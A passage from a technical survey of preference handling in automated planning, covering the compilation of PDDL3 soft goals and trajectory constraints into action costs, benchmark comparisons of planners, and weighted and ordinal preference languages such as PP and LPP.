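The last line is the total weight minus the net benefit, which is also the plan's score on the PDDL3 metric. The compiled costs therefore rank plans by net benefit, as the metric does, and preserve the differences between plans. The costs for the day trip break down as follows.

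| Plan | Cost of visits | Cost of forgoing | Compiled cost | Total weight minus net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Museum only | 4 | 6 | 10 | 16 − 6 |
| Both | 12 | 0 | 12 | 16 − 4 |
| Neither | 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 − 0 |
| Gallery only | 8 | 10 | 18 | 16 − (−2) |

The compilation doesn't preserve ratios, which matters if a planner only guarantees a plan within some percentage of the lowest cost. Seeing both costs 12, which is 20% more than the best plan, but its net benefit is a third lower. If the visitor also had a wish worth 84 that no plan could satisfy, the best plan would cost 94 and seeing both would cost 96, only about 2% more, but their net benefits wouldn't change.

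### Compound conditions and things to avoid

A weight can also apply to a combination of facts. Suppose the visitor gives a weight of 5 to seeing at least one of the two places. The compilation adds a fact meaning "seen something" and two zero-cost actions that make it true, one for a visitor who has seen the museum and one for a visitor who has seen the gallery. Both come after the end action and before collect and forgo. The new fact is then an ordinary soft goal with a weight of 5. For a condition like "(A or B) and (C or D)", the compilation adds a fact for each bracket and another action that requires both facts.

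A negative weight marks a condition to avoid. Keyder and Geffner replace it with a positive weight of the same size on the opposite condition. For example, if seeing both places would tire the visitor out, the modeller could give seeing both a weight of −3. This becomes a weight of 3 on missing at least one of them. The plan with both visits forfeits that 3, so its compiled cost rises from 12 to 15, and the other three plans cost the same as before.

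Unified Planning's *Meta Engines*, a tutorial for a Python planning library, has an example with a negative weight. A robot can move along a row of locations numbered 0 to 9, or take a shortcut from location 4 to location 8. Visiting location 5 has a weight of −5, location 7 a weight of 4, and location 9 a weight of 10. The robot takes the shortcut and gets 10, because the long way would give only 9. When the weight of location 7 is raised to 6, the long way gives 11, and the robot takes it.

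The long way needs nine moves instead of six, but this metric doesn't count moves. If each move cost 1, the shortcut would be better, with a net benefit of 4 against 2. Unified Planning allows only one metric per problem, so a user can't add a metric for action costs alongside the one for goals. The collect and forgo actions avoid this problem by turning the goal weights into action costs, so a single metric can cover both.

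PDDL3 also allows preferences in an action's precondition, with a penalty each time the action is taken while a preference is unmet. In one family of problems from the 2006 competition, a truck should preferably not leave a market while goods are still waiting there. Benton and colleagues split the driving action into two versions, one that requires that no goods are waiting and one that doesn't but includes the penalty. An action with several such preferences needs a version for every subset of them, so the number of versions doubles with each preference. They found that the increase was usually small in practice.

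### How well ordinary planners solve compiled problems

Keyder and Geffner tested the compilation on 180 problems, 30 from each of the six families in the 2008 International Planning Competition's Net Benefit Optimization track. Planners designed for soft goals had already attempted the original problems in that track, which required optimal plans. Keyder and Geffner gave the compiled problems to ordinary cost-based planners, with the same limits of 30 minutes and two gigabytes of memory.

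The best specialised planner, Gamer, had solved 71 problems, while the best ordinary planner, a version of HSP, solved 78. HSP's lead comes entirely from one family, crew planning, where it solved 21 problems and Gamer solved 4. Gamer was ahead by 67 to 57 across the other five families. However, in five of the six families, at least one ordinary planner solved more problems than any specialised planner.

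The compilation didn't help every planner. Mips-XXL solved 55 problems with its soft-goal version and 50 with its ordinary version. HSP improved most, from 49 to 78, but its soft-goal version used a crude method that found an optimal plan for roughly every subset of the soft goals. The ordinary version also used a different search algorithm, so the improvement wasn't entirely due to the compilation.

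A second experiment compared satisficing planners, which look for a good plan in the time available without having to prove that it is the best. LAMA, which had won the 2008 competition's track for ordinary planners of this kind, attempted compiled versions of 110 problems from four families, while three specialised planners attempted the originals. LAMA found the best plan, or tied for it, in 98 problems according to the paper's text, though the figures in its table add up to 97. The best specialised planner, Mips-XXL, did so in 34.

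Benton and colleagues had found the opposite. Their planner YochanPS handles soft goals directly. They compared it with YochanCOST, which they built to use the same kind of search but first compile the soft goals into hard goals and action costs. On five families of problems from the 2006 competition, YochanPS mostly found better plans in three, which involved delivery trucks, a buyer visiting markets, and planetary rovers. In the other two, the plans were about equally good. On the harder rover problems, YochanCOST ran out of time without finding a better plan than the empty one, in which the rover does nothing and forgoes every soft goal.

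One reason was that the estimate guiding the search favoured short plans as well as low-cost ones. Forgoing a soft goal takes a single step, while achieving it can take many. The extra actions also hindered the search, because YochanCOST could give up on a goal at any point in the plan and so had to consider this option at every step for each unachieved goal.

Keyder and Geffner replied that YochanCOST gave up every soft goal because its estimate contained too little information about costs. They also pointed out that it used an earlier version of their compilation, without the fixed order. The fixed order makes the search much smaller. With ten soft goals, a planner that has finished the ordinary part of a plan can reach only 11 different states with the order, compared with 1,024 without it, one for each subset of goals it might have settled so far.

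The results are compatible. Benton and colleagues used similar searches for both planners, so their experiment shows that handling soft goals directly worked better with that kind of search. Keyder and Geffner compared LAMA with planners built by other teams, and LAMA may simply have been a stronger planner. They proved that the cheapest compiled plan has the highest net benefit, but a planner that runs out of time may return a different plan.

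Percassi, Gerevini and Geffner improved LAMA's results on compiled problems by using the forgo costs to rule out bad plans early (*Improving Plan Quality through Heuristics for Guiding and Pruning the Search*, 2017). Suppose the planner has already found the museum-only plan, which costs 10, and is considering a plan that goes straight to the station. The visitor can't get back into town from there, so this plan must forgo both visits and will cost at least 16. The planner can drop it immediately. With this rule, LAMA scored 239.7 for plan quality across the test problems. Two planners that handle soft goals directly scored 239.9 and 220.1, so by then neither approach had a clear advantage.

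### What the weights have to mean

The proof takes the weights as given, so someone has to know them. They also have to share a unit with the action costs.

Suppose the visitor rated the museum 10 and the gallery 6 for interest, while the costs are in euros. On a scale with numbers twice as high, the same ratings would be 20 and 12. Visiting only the museum would then have a net benefit of 16 and visiting both would have 20, so the planner would add the gallery even though the visitor's wishes are the same. The weights therefore have to show how much of the cost each wish is worth, as well as how the wishes compare with one another.

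In *Oversubscription Planning as Classical Planning with Multiple Cost Functions*, Katz, Keyder and colleagues (2019) adapted the compilation for problems where worth and cost have no common unit. They call these oversubscription problems, and use "net benefit" only for cases where the two are comparable. Each action gets two costs. The first is its original cost, which counts towards a fixed budget. The second is zero for the original actions and equal to the weight for forgo actions, and the planner minimises its total.

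The visitor sees only the museum with a budget of 10, and both the museum and the gallery with a budget of 12. Doubling all the weights changes neither plan. However, the planner will spend any amount within the budget for the smallest gain. With a budget of 12, it would spend 8 on the gallery even if the gallery's weight were 0.1. Somebody also has to choose the budget, and the planner has to be able to track it.

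Katz and colleagues also describe a version without collect and forgo actions, where each action's second cost reflects how much it changes the total worth of the current state. Visiting the museum would then have a second cost of −10. This keeps the problem smaller, but the planner has to handle negative costs, which can make the search harder.

The compilation also assumes that each weight is added independently, so the gallery is worth 6 whether or not the visitor has seen the museum. A modeller can correct for exceptions by putting weights on combinations, like the −3 for tiredness, but has to think of each one. Because the collect and forgo actions check only the final state, a preference about the order or timing of events needs extra facts that record what happened earlier.

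### Soft goals in recent planners

*Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) describes Keyder and Geffner's compilation as the most common approach to net-benefit problems in practice. Work from 2025 and 2026 still penalises plans for the goals they miss, but in different ways. Wang and colleagues kept SMOOTHIE's model of the network separate from the search partly so that users could add preferences without changing the search.

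Some planners can also replace a goal with a substitute instead of dropping it. In *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (2025), a shopper wants bread and ice cream from a supermarket. If the full task is impossible, getting the bread from a local bakery incurs a penalty of 5, getting the ice cream from the nearest shop 7, and doing without ice cream 12. The user still has to set these penalties.

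Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya (2026), in *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*, start from a finished plan whose budget has been cut. In space operations, for example, operators may prefer skipping some tasks in a command sequence to uploading a new, unchecked one. The method deletes actions from the plan to keep the most valuable goals within the new budget, without adding or reordering anything. As in the work of Katz and colleagues, the goals' weights don't have to be in the same unit as the costs.

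Del Toro and colleagues tried two ways of choosing which actions to delete, with goal weights from 1 to 10. The first, a planner designed for oversubscription problems, solved 169 of 266 problems when the budget was 25% of the original plan's cost, and 154 when it was 75%. A larger budget allows more combinations of actions, which can make the search harder. The second was integer programming, a general optimisation method, with a yes-or-no variable for whether to keep each action. Their improved version of the integer program solved all 266 problems at every budget.

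Some new planners still handle soft goals directly. *Situated Planning with Soft Goals* (Coles, Karpas and colleagues, 2026) deals with cases where time passes while the planner searches, so a good plan may arrive too late to use. The paper's planner estimates how long it would take to complete each unfinished plan with different subsets of the soft goals. The cost of each outcome is the total weight of the goals it misses.

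In their example, the planner has time to work on only one of two unfinished plans. The first will produce a plan that costs 15. The second has a 50% chance of producing a plan that costs 5 and otherwise produces nothing, and having no plan costs 100. The expected cost is 15 for the first and 52.5 for the second, so the planner should choose the first. But if it already has a plan that costs 20 to fall back on, the expected cost of the second drops to 12.5, making it the better choice. In tests on modified competition problems, the new method often missed fewer soft goals than an earlier planner that kept searching after finding its first plan. On one satellite problem, the average number of missed goals fell from 11.6 to zero, though on another it rose from 2 to 3.

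## Preferences about the order and timing of events in a plan

Suppose the visitor also wants lunch, preferably after seeing the museum. One plan has the visitor see the museum, eat lunch and then go to the station, and another puts lunch before the museum. Both plans end in the same state, with the visitor at the station, having eaten and seen the museum. Collect and forgo actions therefore add the same cost to both plans unless the planning model records the order of events as they happen.

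### The PDDL3 operators

PDDL3 has a small set of operators for preferences about the order and timing of events. Each operator applies to the whole sequence of states a plan passes through.

| Operator | Everyday wish | When a plan satisfies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `(always A)` | Stay on step-free routes all day | A holds in every state |
| `(sometime A)` | Walk through the park at some point | A holds in at least one state |
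| `(at-most-once A)` | Don't cross to the far bank twice | A holds for at most one unbroken stretch |
| `(sometime-before A B)` | See the museum (B) before lunch (A) | If A ever holds, B held in an earlier state |
| `(sometime-after A B)` | Whenever the children eat ice cream (A), they wash their hands afterwards (B) | Whenever A holds, B holds then or later |
| `(within t A)` | Have lunch by one o'clock | A holds in some state no later than time t |

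In models without a clock, the deadline in `within` is a number of plan steps. A related operator, `always-within`, sets a deadline relative to an event. Gerevini and Long use it for goods that spoil, which should reach a depot within 2,390 time units of being loaded onto a truck.

The formal definitions don't always match what people mean. For a plan that passes through states $s_0,\dots,s_n$, the definition of `sometime-before` is

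$$\forall i:\ s_i\models A\ \Rightarrow\ \exists j<i:\ s_j\models B$$

A visitor who skips lunch satisfies "museum before lunch", because A never holds, but one who has lunch and skips the museum violates it. If the museum is worth 10 and the order is worth 3, the second visitor's plan loses 13. Someone who says "museum before lunch" may mean only that the museum should come first if they do both. If the model had a fact `in-museum`, true only during the visit, the modeller could write this as `(always (not (and (in-museum) (had-lunch))))`.

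Gerevini and Long left some preferences out of this version of the language. These include a minimum stay, such as at least two days in each city on a tour, and a condition that lasts until something else happens, such as a truck waiting at the depot until it is loaded.

### Tracking "museum before lunch" with an automaton

A planner can track a preference with an automaton, which has a few positions and rules for moving between them. *Searching for Good Solutions in Goal-Dense Search Spaces* (Coles and Coles, 2013) draws the automaton for `sometime-before` with three positions, which can be labelled "open", "kept" and "broken". For the preference to see the museum before lunch, the automaton starts in "open". It moves to "kept" if the visitor sees the museum first, or to "broken" if the visitor has lunch first, and then stays there. A plan satisfies the preference if the automaton ends in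 "open" or "kept".

Some planners store these positions themselves. For other planners, a compilation can turn the positions into ordinary facts and add the rules to the actions. In the day trip, `order-open` is true at the start, and the two actions become:

```
(:action visit-museum
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (normal-mode) (in-town))
  :effect (and (seen-museum)
               (increase (total-cost) 4)
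               (when (order-open)             ; new
                 (and (order-kept)
                      (not (order-open))))))

(:action have-lunch
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (normal-mode) (in-town))
  :effect (and (had-lunch)
               (when (order-open)             ; new
                 (and (order-broken)
                      (not (order-open))))))
```

The word `when` introduces a conditional effect, which happens only if its condition is true when the action starts. After the end action, the plan collects the order preference if `order-broken` is false; otherwise, it forgoes the preference at a cost of 3.

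Suppose lunch is a hard goal and costs the same in every plan, so we can set its cost to zero. The café is near the start and the museum is near the station, so seeing the museum first means walking back for lunch, which adds 2 to the plan's cost (the code leaves this out). The costs then add up as follows.

| Stage | Museum first: position | Cost so far | Lunch first: position | Cost so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
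| Start | open | 0 | open | 0 |
| After the first stop | kept | 4 | broken | 0 |
| After the second stop | kept | 6 | broken | 4 |
| After settling the order | kept | 6 | broken | 7 |
| After forgoing the gallery | kept | 12 | broken | 13 |

The planner schedules the museum visit first. If the preference for that order had a weight of only 1, the plan with lunch first would cost 11 and would be the better one.

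Wright, Mattmüller and Nebel automate this construction in *Compiling Away Soft Trajectory Constraints in Planning*. Their method accepts any formula in linear temporal logic on finite traces, a formal language for statements about sequences of states. This covers the PDDL3 operators, with deadlines counted in steps, and conditions with "until". The method converts each formula into an automaton, stores the automaton's position in a new variable, and adds conditional effects to every action to update that variable. A final action adds the weight of each preference whose automaton ended in a violating position to the plan's cost. Wright and colleagues show that splitting this action into simple steps produces essentially the same end, collect and forgo actions as Keyder and Geffner's method.

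The drawback is the size of the automaton, which in the worst case grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

The same tracking works for hard constraints. *When Automata Meet Streams* (Zaman and Neary, 2026) uses it for robots that must, for example, move a white block before a red one. Much like a forbidden move in Krarup and colleagues' warehouse, breaking a rule deletes a fact that the goal requires, so the planner can abandon the plan immediately.

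### Tracking preferences without automata

Percassi and Gerevini (2019), in *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata*, add at most two facts per preference. For "museum before lunch", these are "museum seen" and "order violated". Visiting the museum makes the first fact true. Having lunch makes the second true if the first is still false. The day-trip model already has `seen-museum`, but the first fact has to be added when the condition is temporary, such as being in the museum.

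The other operators need slightly different rules:

- An `always` preference becomes violated the first time its condition is false, and stays violated.
- An `at-most-once` preference becomes violated when its condition becomes true again after a break, so it also needs a "seen" fact.
- A `sometime` preference usually starts out violated, and the violation disappears once the condition has been true.
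- A `sometime-after` preference can switch back and forth. Eating ice cream violates it until the children wash their hands, and another ice cream violates it again.

Before adding any effects, Percassi and Gerevini's compiler works out which actions could affect each preference. Visiting the gallery can't affect the order of the museum visit and lunch, so that action stays unchanged. Wright and colleagues' method adds the same tracking effects to every action, which makes the compiled problem larger. However, Percassi and Gerevini's method doesn't cover deadlines or other preferences with explicit times.

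Many planners don't accept conditional effects, so the compiler may have to remove them as well. It can do this by splitting an action into versions, as Benton and colleagues did for preferences in preconditions. Ceriani and Gerevini, in *Planning with Always Preferences by Compilation into STRIPS with Action Costs*, point out that an action that could violate 20 preferences would then need $2^{20}$ versions, more than a million. They instead replace the original action with 40 actions, two for each preference. One of the two applies when the original action would violate the preference, and the other when it wouldn't. To carry out the original action, the planner applies one from each pair in a fixed order. This makes plans longer but keeps the model small. Percassi and Gerevini use a similar technique.

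### Charging and refunding during the plan

If the planner adds the cost of violated preferences only at the end, an unfinished plan that puts lunch before the museum has no higher cost than one that could still satisfy the preference. Wright and colleagues therefore tried a second version, which adds a preference's weight to the cost as soon as the preference is violated and subtracts it if the preference is satisfied again. For "museum before lunch", if lunch comes first, this version adds 3 at lunch and never subtracts it. If hand-washing has a weight of 2, each round of ice cream adds 2 and washing hands afterwards subtracts it.

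These charges add up to the right total. Let $v_k$ be 1 if the preference is in a violating position after step $k$ and 0 if it isn't. The charges over a plan of $n$ steps are

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}w\,(v_k-v_{k-1})=w\,(v_n-v_0)$$

because all the terms in between cancel. If the preference starts out violated, the compilation adds $w$ once more at the end. The total is then $w$ for a plan that ends in violation and 0 for any other plan, so the best plan stays the same.

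The refunds are negative action costs, which few planners accept. Wright and colleagues tried raising the costs to avoid negative numbers, but the lowest-cost compiled plan was then no longer always the best plan for the original problem. Their adjusted costs add a preference's weight again for every step the plan spends in a violating position. Suppose a preference with weight 10 takes three steps to satisfy, and the steps have no cost of their own. The first two steps leave it unsatisfied and add 10 each, while doing nothing adds 10 in total. If there are no hard goals, the planner will do nothing.

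Even the version with correct refunds brought little benefit in tests. With a basic search that used no estimate of the remaining cost, the share of problems solved optimally fell from 17.1% to 16.4% for planetary rovers and from 24.8% to 23.4% for storage, but rose from 18.8% to 19.2% for delivery trucks. Recalculating the cost at every action took up much of the time that the earlier charges might have saved.

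They also measured how often plans satisfied preferences by accident, when violations carried no penalty. In the storage problems that the planner solved, plans satisfied 48.4% of the trajectory preferences without a penalty and 99.9% with one. In the rover problems, the figures were 20.2% and 47.1%. In the truck problems, plans satisfied all the preferences either way, because the planner solved only the easy problems.

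### Compiled preferences compared with native planning

Percassi and Gerevini's method solved more problems optimally than Wright and colleagues' first version, which adds the penalties for unmet preferences at the end of the plan. Using the same basic search, Percassi and Gerevini's method solved 57% of the storage problems, 24% of the rover problems and 24% of the truck problems, on a slower computer and with half the time limit. The comparison is approximate because the two teams built their test problems from different random samples of preferences.

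To compare plan quality, Percassi and Gerevini ran seven ordinary planners on compiled versions of all 100 problems from the 2006 competition's track for trajectory preferences. They ran LPRPG-P, a 2011 planner that tracks preferences natively, on the original problems. A planner's score on each problem was the cost of the best known plan divided by the cost of its own plan, or 0 if it found no plan. The table compares LPRPG-P with the best of the ordinary planners, a version of LAMA, first on the full metric and then on one kind of preference at a time.

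| Preferences counted | Maximum score | LAMA, compiled | LPRPG-P, native |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100 | 78.5 | 69.8 |
| Always | 100 | 88.9 | 52.5 |
| Sometime before | 80 | 75.6 | 45.1 |
| At most once | 80 | 73.3 | 47.1 |
| Sometime | 60 | 44.3 | 41.4 |
| Soft goals | 80 | 66.9 | 70.5 |

Five of the seven ordinary planners beat LPRPG-P overall. Some were several years newer than LPRPG-P, but the standard 2011 version of LAMA also scored higher than it, with 73.9. Percassi and Gerevini left out two newer native planners because they often crashed on these problems.

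LAMA led by a large margin only on preferences that a plan can often satisfy by doing nothing. For example, a visitor who stays at home never crosses the river twice or has lunch before seeing the museum. Soft goals usually require action, and LPRPG-P was slightly ahead on those. In the shopping problems, where soft goals accounted for much of the weight, LPRPG-P scored 18.7 out of 20 and LAMA scored 8.3.

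Ceriani and Gerevini's largest truck problem had 17 soft goals and 99 `always` preferences, each worth 1. LAMA's plan achieved none of the soft goals but satisfied 77% of the `always` preferences, while LPRPG-P's plan achieved 47% of the soft goals and satisfied 51% of the `always` preferences. LAMA's plan scored better on the metric because it satisfied about 76 preferences in total, against 58 for LPRPG-P's. A user who cared mainly about the soft goals would have needed to give them much higher weights.

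### Why preferences mislead the search

Planners often decide where to search by estimating how many actions separate a state from the nearest goal state. If the visitor has no train to catch and everything else is a preference, doing nothing is a valid plan. As Coles and Coles point out, every state is then already a goal state, so the estimated distance is always zero and gives the planner no guidance.

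The planner could instead estimate the distance to a state that satisfies every preference that is still achievable. But it might then overlook a state one or two actions away from completing a plan better than the best found so far.

Coles and Coles compute several estimates for each state. Their planner first makes a rough plan for all the preferences it can still reach, ignoring that actions can make facts false, and labels each action with the preferences it serves. It then works out how short the plan would be without some of those preferences, and the resulting penalty. If visits in the day trip had no cost, the estimates at the start would be no steps with a penalty of 16, one step with a penalty of 6, and two steps with no penalty. A planner whose best plan so far had a penalty of 16 would look for an improvement one step away. Once it had found the museum plan, with a penalty of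 6, it would need two steps to do better.

The planner alternates between states that look close to an improvement and states that look close to satisfying everything. After half the available time, it goes back to using only the second kind. In tests on competition problems, the best version found the best plan, or tied for it, on 265 problems, compared with 160 for the original planner and 132 for a version that always tried the nearest improvement first.

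Coles and Coles also compared their planner with LAMA on problems with soft goals. Their planner handled the soft goals natively, and they compiled the problems for LAMA. Their planner found the better plan 56 times and LAMA 21 times, with 71 ties. LAMA did well where action costs made up much of the total, and their planner did well where the main difficulty was choosing between soft goals. This may be one reason earlier comparisons of native and compiled planning disagreed.

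### Ordering changes to a computer network

Wang and colleagues use conditional effects in SMOOTHIE to encode preferences such as applying update A before update B, an approach inspired partly by Percassi and Gerevini's work. If the planner applies A when B is already in place, the fact `violated` becomes true. This blocks all further updates until the planner uses the action `pay-penalty`, which adds 100 to the cost and makes the fact false again.

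All the preferences share this one fact. Suppose the operators want A before both B and C. Applying A last violates two preferences but incurs only one penalty, so the lowest-cost plan isn't necessarily the one that satisfies the most preferences. The shared penalty also prevents operators from giving one preference more weight than another. Giving each preference its own fact and penalty would solve both problems.

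The published PDDL has another gap. The goal requires only that every update has been applied, so a plan that leaves A until last can finish without incurring the penalty. Requiring `violated` to be false at the end would fix this. The listing is abridged, and the working system may already include such a condition.

Wang and colleagues tested SMOOTHIE on simulated migrations in 87 network layouts with 5 to 82 switches. Many of the migrations needed no planner because every order of updates was safe. They gave each remaining problem one random preference about the order of two updates. ENHSP, the only one of their three planners that could handle these preferences, found the best plan for all but five problems, usually within 100 seconds. Without preferences, the fastest planner found a safe order in less than a second every time. The tests didn't measure how well SMOOTHIE handles conflicting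 preferences.

The researchers also tried a language model, ChatGPT-5.6 Sol, as the planner. In preliminary tests, it usually found a safe order on the first attempt. When it also had to find the best plan, it often needed more attempts, and its answer wasn't guaranteed to be the best.

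## Preferences that depend on each other or come without numbers

Suppose the visitor values the museum at 5 and an afternoon concert at 5, but values the two together at only 4, because after the museum they would be too tired to enjoy the music. A planner that adds separate weights of 5 and 5 would value the pair at 10. If each visit costs 2, it would choose both, for a calculated net benefit of 10 − 4 = 6. The visitor's actual net benefit would be 4 − 4 = 0, while either visit alone would have given 5 − 2 = 3.

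Changing the two weights doesn't help, because separate weights make the concert add the same amount to a plan's worth whatever else the plan contains. For this visitor, the concert adds 5 to an empty day but subtracts 1 from a day with the museum, and one weight can't represent both effects. An extra weight of −6 on "museum and concert" gives the right total, since 5 + 5 − 6 = 4. A planner that can't handle negative weights can instead apply a penalty of 6 for doing both, as in Keyder and Geffner's compilation.

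### Which preferences weights can represent

A utility function assigns a number to every combination of wishes that a plan might satisfy. A modeller can build one by attaching weights to logical formulas and adding up the weights of the formulas that are true. *Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals* (Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues, 2009) shows which utility functions this method can represent. If each formula is a single fact, the method can represent only functions in which each fact always adds the same amount. If formulas can also join facts with "and", and weights can be negative, it can represent every utility function.

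There is exactly one way to do this with "and" alone. Let $u(Y)$ be the worth of satisfying the wishes in the set $Y$ and no others. The weight on satisfying all the wishes in a set $X$ must then be

$$w_X=\sum_{Y\subseteq X}(-1)^{|X\setminus Y|}\,u(Y)$$

The sign is positive when $Y$ leaves out an even number of the wishes in $X$, and negative when it leaves out an odd number. For the museum and the concert, this gives

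$$u(\text{both})-u(\text{museum})-u(\text{concert})+u(\text{neither})=4-5-5+0=-6$$

The number of weights can become a problem as the number of wishes grows. Suppose a visitor wants to see at least one of the town's museums, which is worth 1, and gets nothing more from seeing others. With three museums, the formula needs seven weights: 1 on each museum, −1 on each pair and 1 on all three together. With $n$ museums, it needs $2^n-1$ weights, all of them nonzero, so 20 museums need 1,048,575.

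However, a single weight of 1 on "museum 1 or museum 2 or … or museum 20" represents the same preference. Conversely, a preference only for seeing every museum needs one weight if the formulas can use "and", but exponentially many if they can use only "or". A modeller should therefore have both "and" and "or" available. Even then, someone whose values for the combinations followed no pattern would have to supply about as many numbers as there are combinations.

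Most people's wishes probably interact less than this. If they interact only in pairs, 20 wishes need at most 20 single weights and 190 pair weights. Uckelman and colleagues show that allowing "or" and "not" in formulas that mention at most two facts doesn't let them express any more utility functions.

Restricting weights to positive numbers rules out some kinds of interaction. With positive weights on single facts and on facts joined by "and", two wishes together are worth at least the sum of their separate values, which suits a castle visit and a guided tour of the castle. If the facts are joined by "or" instead, the two wishes are worth at most that sum, which suits two similar museums. Neither version can represent the tired visitor, because satisfying another wish never lowers the total. Representing that visitor requires a negative weight or the word "not", for example weights of 5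 on "museum and not concert", 5 on "concert and not museum", and 4 on "museum and concert".

Interactions also make it harder to find the best combination. If every combination is possible and only individual wishes have weights, the planner can keep the wishes with positive weights and drop the rest. Once pairs can have weights too, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Planning for net benefit is at least this hard in the worst case even without weights on pairs, because the planner also has to find actions that achieve the combination.

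### Strict priority

Some people rank their wishes and refuse to trade a higher one for any number of lower ones. Suppose the museum comes first, then the concert, then lunch by one o'clock, then a walk in the park. Weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 represent this ranking. A plan with only the museum is worth 8, and a plan with the other three is worth 7.

With $n$ yes-or-no wishes, the wish at rank $r$ gets the weight $2^{n-r}$, which is always 1 more than all the lower weights together:

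$$2^{n-r}>2^{n-r-1}+\dots+2+1=2^{n-r}-1$$

Son and Pontelli proved in *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming* that these weights rank plans exactly as comparing them wish by wish, starting with the most important, would. These are the smallest whole-number weights that work if any combination of wishes might be possible. The lowest weight must be at least 1, and each of the others must be greater than the sum of those below it, so the minimums are 1, 2, 4 and so on.

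The proof leaves out action costs, which can change the ranking. If the museum costs 4 and the other three wishes cost nothing, the museum has a net benefit of 4 and the others have a combined net benefit of 7. To prevent this, the modeller can multiply all the weights by a number greater than any difference in cost between plans. If no plan costs more than 30, multiplying by 31 gives weights of 248, 124, 62 and 31. Costs then matter only between plans that satisfy the same wishes.

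But this also means that the planner will spend 30 on a walk in the park, the wish the visitor cares about least. The visitor ranked the museum above the concert and the concert above the park, but didn't say how much money any of them was worth. If the planner should be able to skip the park when it costs too much, the modeller has to give the park an ordinary weight and scale up only the weights for the museum and the concert.

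The weights also grow quickly. With 20 wishes, the highest weight is 524,288 before any scaling, and with 63 the total reaches the largest number a signed 64-bit integer can hold. If a planner only guarantees a plan within 1% of the lowest cost, a large weight on an unsatisfiable wish can also let it ignore smaller weights, as with the wish worth 84 in the day trip. If no plan can satisfy the first of the 20 wishes, such a planner could ignore the twelve lowest. Comparing plans one rank at a time avoids these large numbers, but the planner has to support it.

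### Ranking plans without weights

Son and Pontelli designed a language, PP, in which users describe and rank their wishes without choosing weights. Its simplest statements, basic desires, are yes-or-no conditions on a plan. They can refer to actions as well as facts, so a user can distinguish "never call a taxi" from "never have a taxi outside my home". A taxi that a neighbour called violates only the second. Users can rank basic desires by importance and combine several such rankings.

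In one example, someone has to get to school and buy coffee on the way. They would like the fastest transport on every leg of the trip, which means taking taxis, but also the cheapest, which means walking. They can rank speed above cost if they are in a hurry, or do the opposite if they have time to spare.

A person who doesn't want to put either first can combine the two with the operator `|`. One plan is then better than another if it is better in one respect and at least as good in the other. Walking the whole way beats walking to the coffee shop and taking a taxi from there, because only the first plan is as cheap as possible and neither is as fast as possible. But walking the whole way and taking taxis the whole way are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. PP's stricter operator, `&`, requires a plan to be better in both respects. No plan here is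 both fastest and cheapest, so `&` leaves every pair of plans unranked.

To find a plan, Son and Pontelli translate these statements into numbers. They give the items in each ranking weights that double with each step up, and for `|` and `&` they add the scores of the two parts. If the user's statements make one plan better than another, the better plan always gets the higher score, so the user's statements never make another plan better than the one with the highest score. However, the scores also rank plans that the user left unranked.

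For example, suppose one ranking puts comfort above safety, another puts cost above speed, and the user joins them with `&`. One plan is comfortable and safe but expensive and slow, so it scores 2 + 1 = 3. Another is fast but has none of the other qualities, so it scores 1. Each plan is better on one of the rankings, so they are incomparable and the user might have chosen either, but the planner will always return the first.

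### Values for alternatives

In *Specifying and computing preferred plans*, Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith (2011) argue that purely ordinal preferences, which rank options without showing how far apart they are, leave too many plans incomparable and can be combined in only a few ways. Their language, LPP, builds on PP but gives each alternative a value for how far it is from the ideal. The values can be numbers from 0 (ideal) to 1, or words such as "best", "good", "indifferent", "bad" and "worst".

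In their example, Claire is tired and hungry, and wants to end the evening at home and fed. Each option has a value, and lower values are better. For food, spaghetti has a value of 0, pizza 0.4 and crêpes 0.5. She also wants to avoid a long wait, so takeaway has a value of 0, cooking without leaving home 0.2, a restaurant 0.7, and cooking after a trip to the shop 0.9.

| Plan | Food | Wait | Worse of the two | Sum |
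| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order a pizza | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cook crêpes at home | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Eat spaghetti at a restaurant | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Buy ingredients and cook spaghetti | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Claire can combine the two preferences in several ways. In LPP, `&` uses the worse of the two values, which puts the pizza first. `|` uses the better one, which makes every plan except the crêpes ideal. If food has strict priority, the restaurant comes first. If she adds the values, the pizza comes first and the crêpes tie with the restaurant for second. `leximin` compares each plan's better value first and uses the other to break ties, which puts the pizza first and the crêpes last. Claire's choice of rule can therefore matter as much as her choice of values.

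LPP also has conditional preferences, such as "If I already have the ingredients for something I can make, I'd rather stay in and cook." If the condition is false, the preference counts as fully satisfied.

Since all the values lie on one scale, any two plans can be ranked or tied. This is convenient for a planner, but most of the rules assume that a value means the same thing for every wish. Even if the scale uses words, a "good" meal has to be as good as a "good" wait. Strict priority doesn't need this assumption, because it never compares food with waiting.

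PPLAN, the planner for LPP, gives each unfinished plan an optimistic value by assuming that every preference still open will be satisfied. Extending the plan can never improve on this value. PPLAN always extends the plan with the best optimistic value, so its answer is provably the best among plans up to a chosen length. Bienvenu and colleagues tested it on 60 versions of the dinner problem. In 55 of them, it examined fewer unfinished plans than two basic search methods, even though those methods started with the value of the best plan.

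PPLAN's estimate doesn't always reward progress, though. If Claire wants a clean kitchen at some point, that wish stays open until the plan ends, so a plan in which she has already cleaned scores no better than one in which she hasn't started. Adding a few hard constraints sped up the search considerably. They ruled out two drives in a row, and ordering or cooking food without eating it straight afterwards. On the hardest problem, the number of unfinished plans fell from 51,753 to 8,157.

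### Preferences about how to carry out a task

Hierarchical task network (HTN) planners start from a list of tasks and break each one into smaller tasks until only actions remain. The planning model includes methods for doing this, such as arranging transport by booking a flight and then paying for it.

*On Planning with Preferences in HTN* (Sohrabi and McIlraith, 2009) extends LPP to cover tasks and methods. A traveller can prefer to arrange transport by car (0) rather than by plane (0.4), or to book a hotel before arranging transport. They can also prefer the train to a car and a car to a flight if the destination is within driving distance. Because preferences can refer to whole tasks, the traveller doesn't have to list every action that a task might involve.

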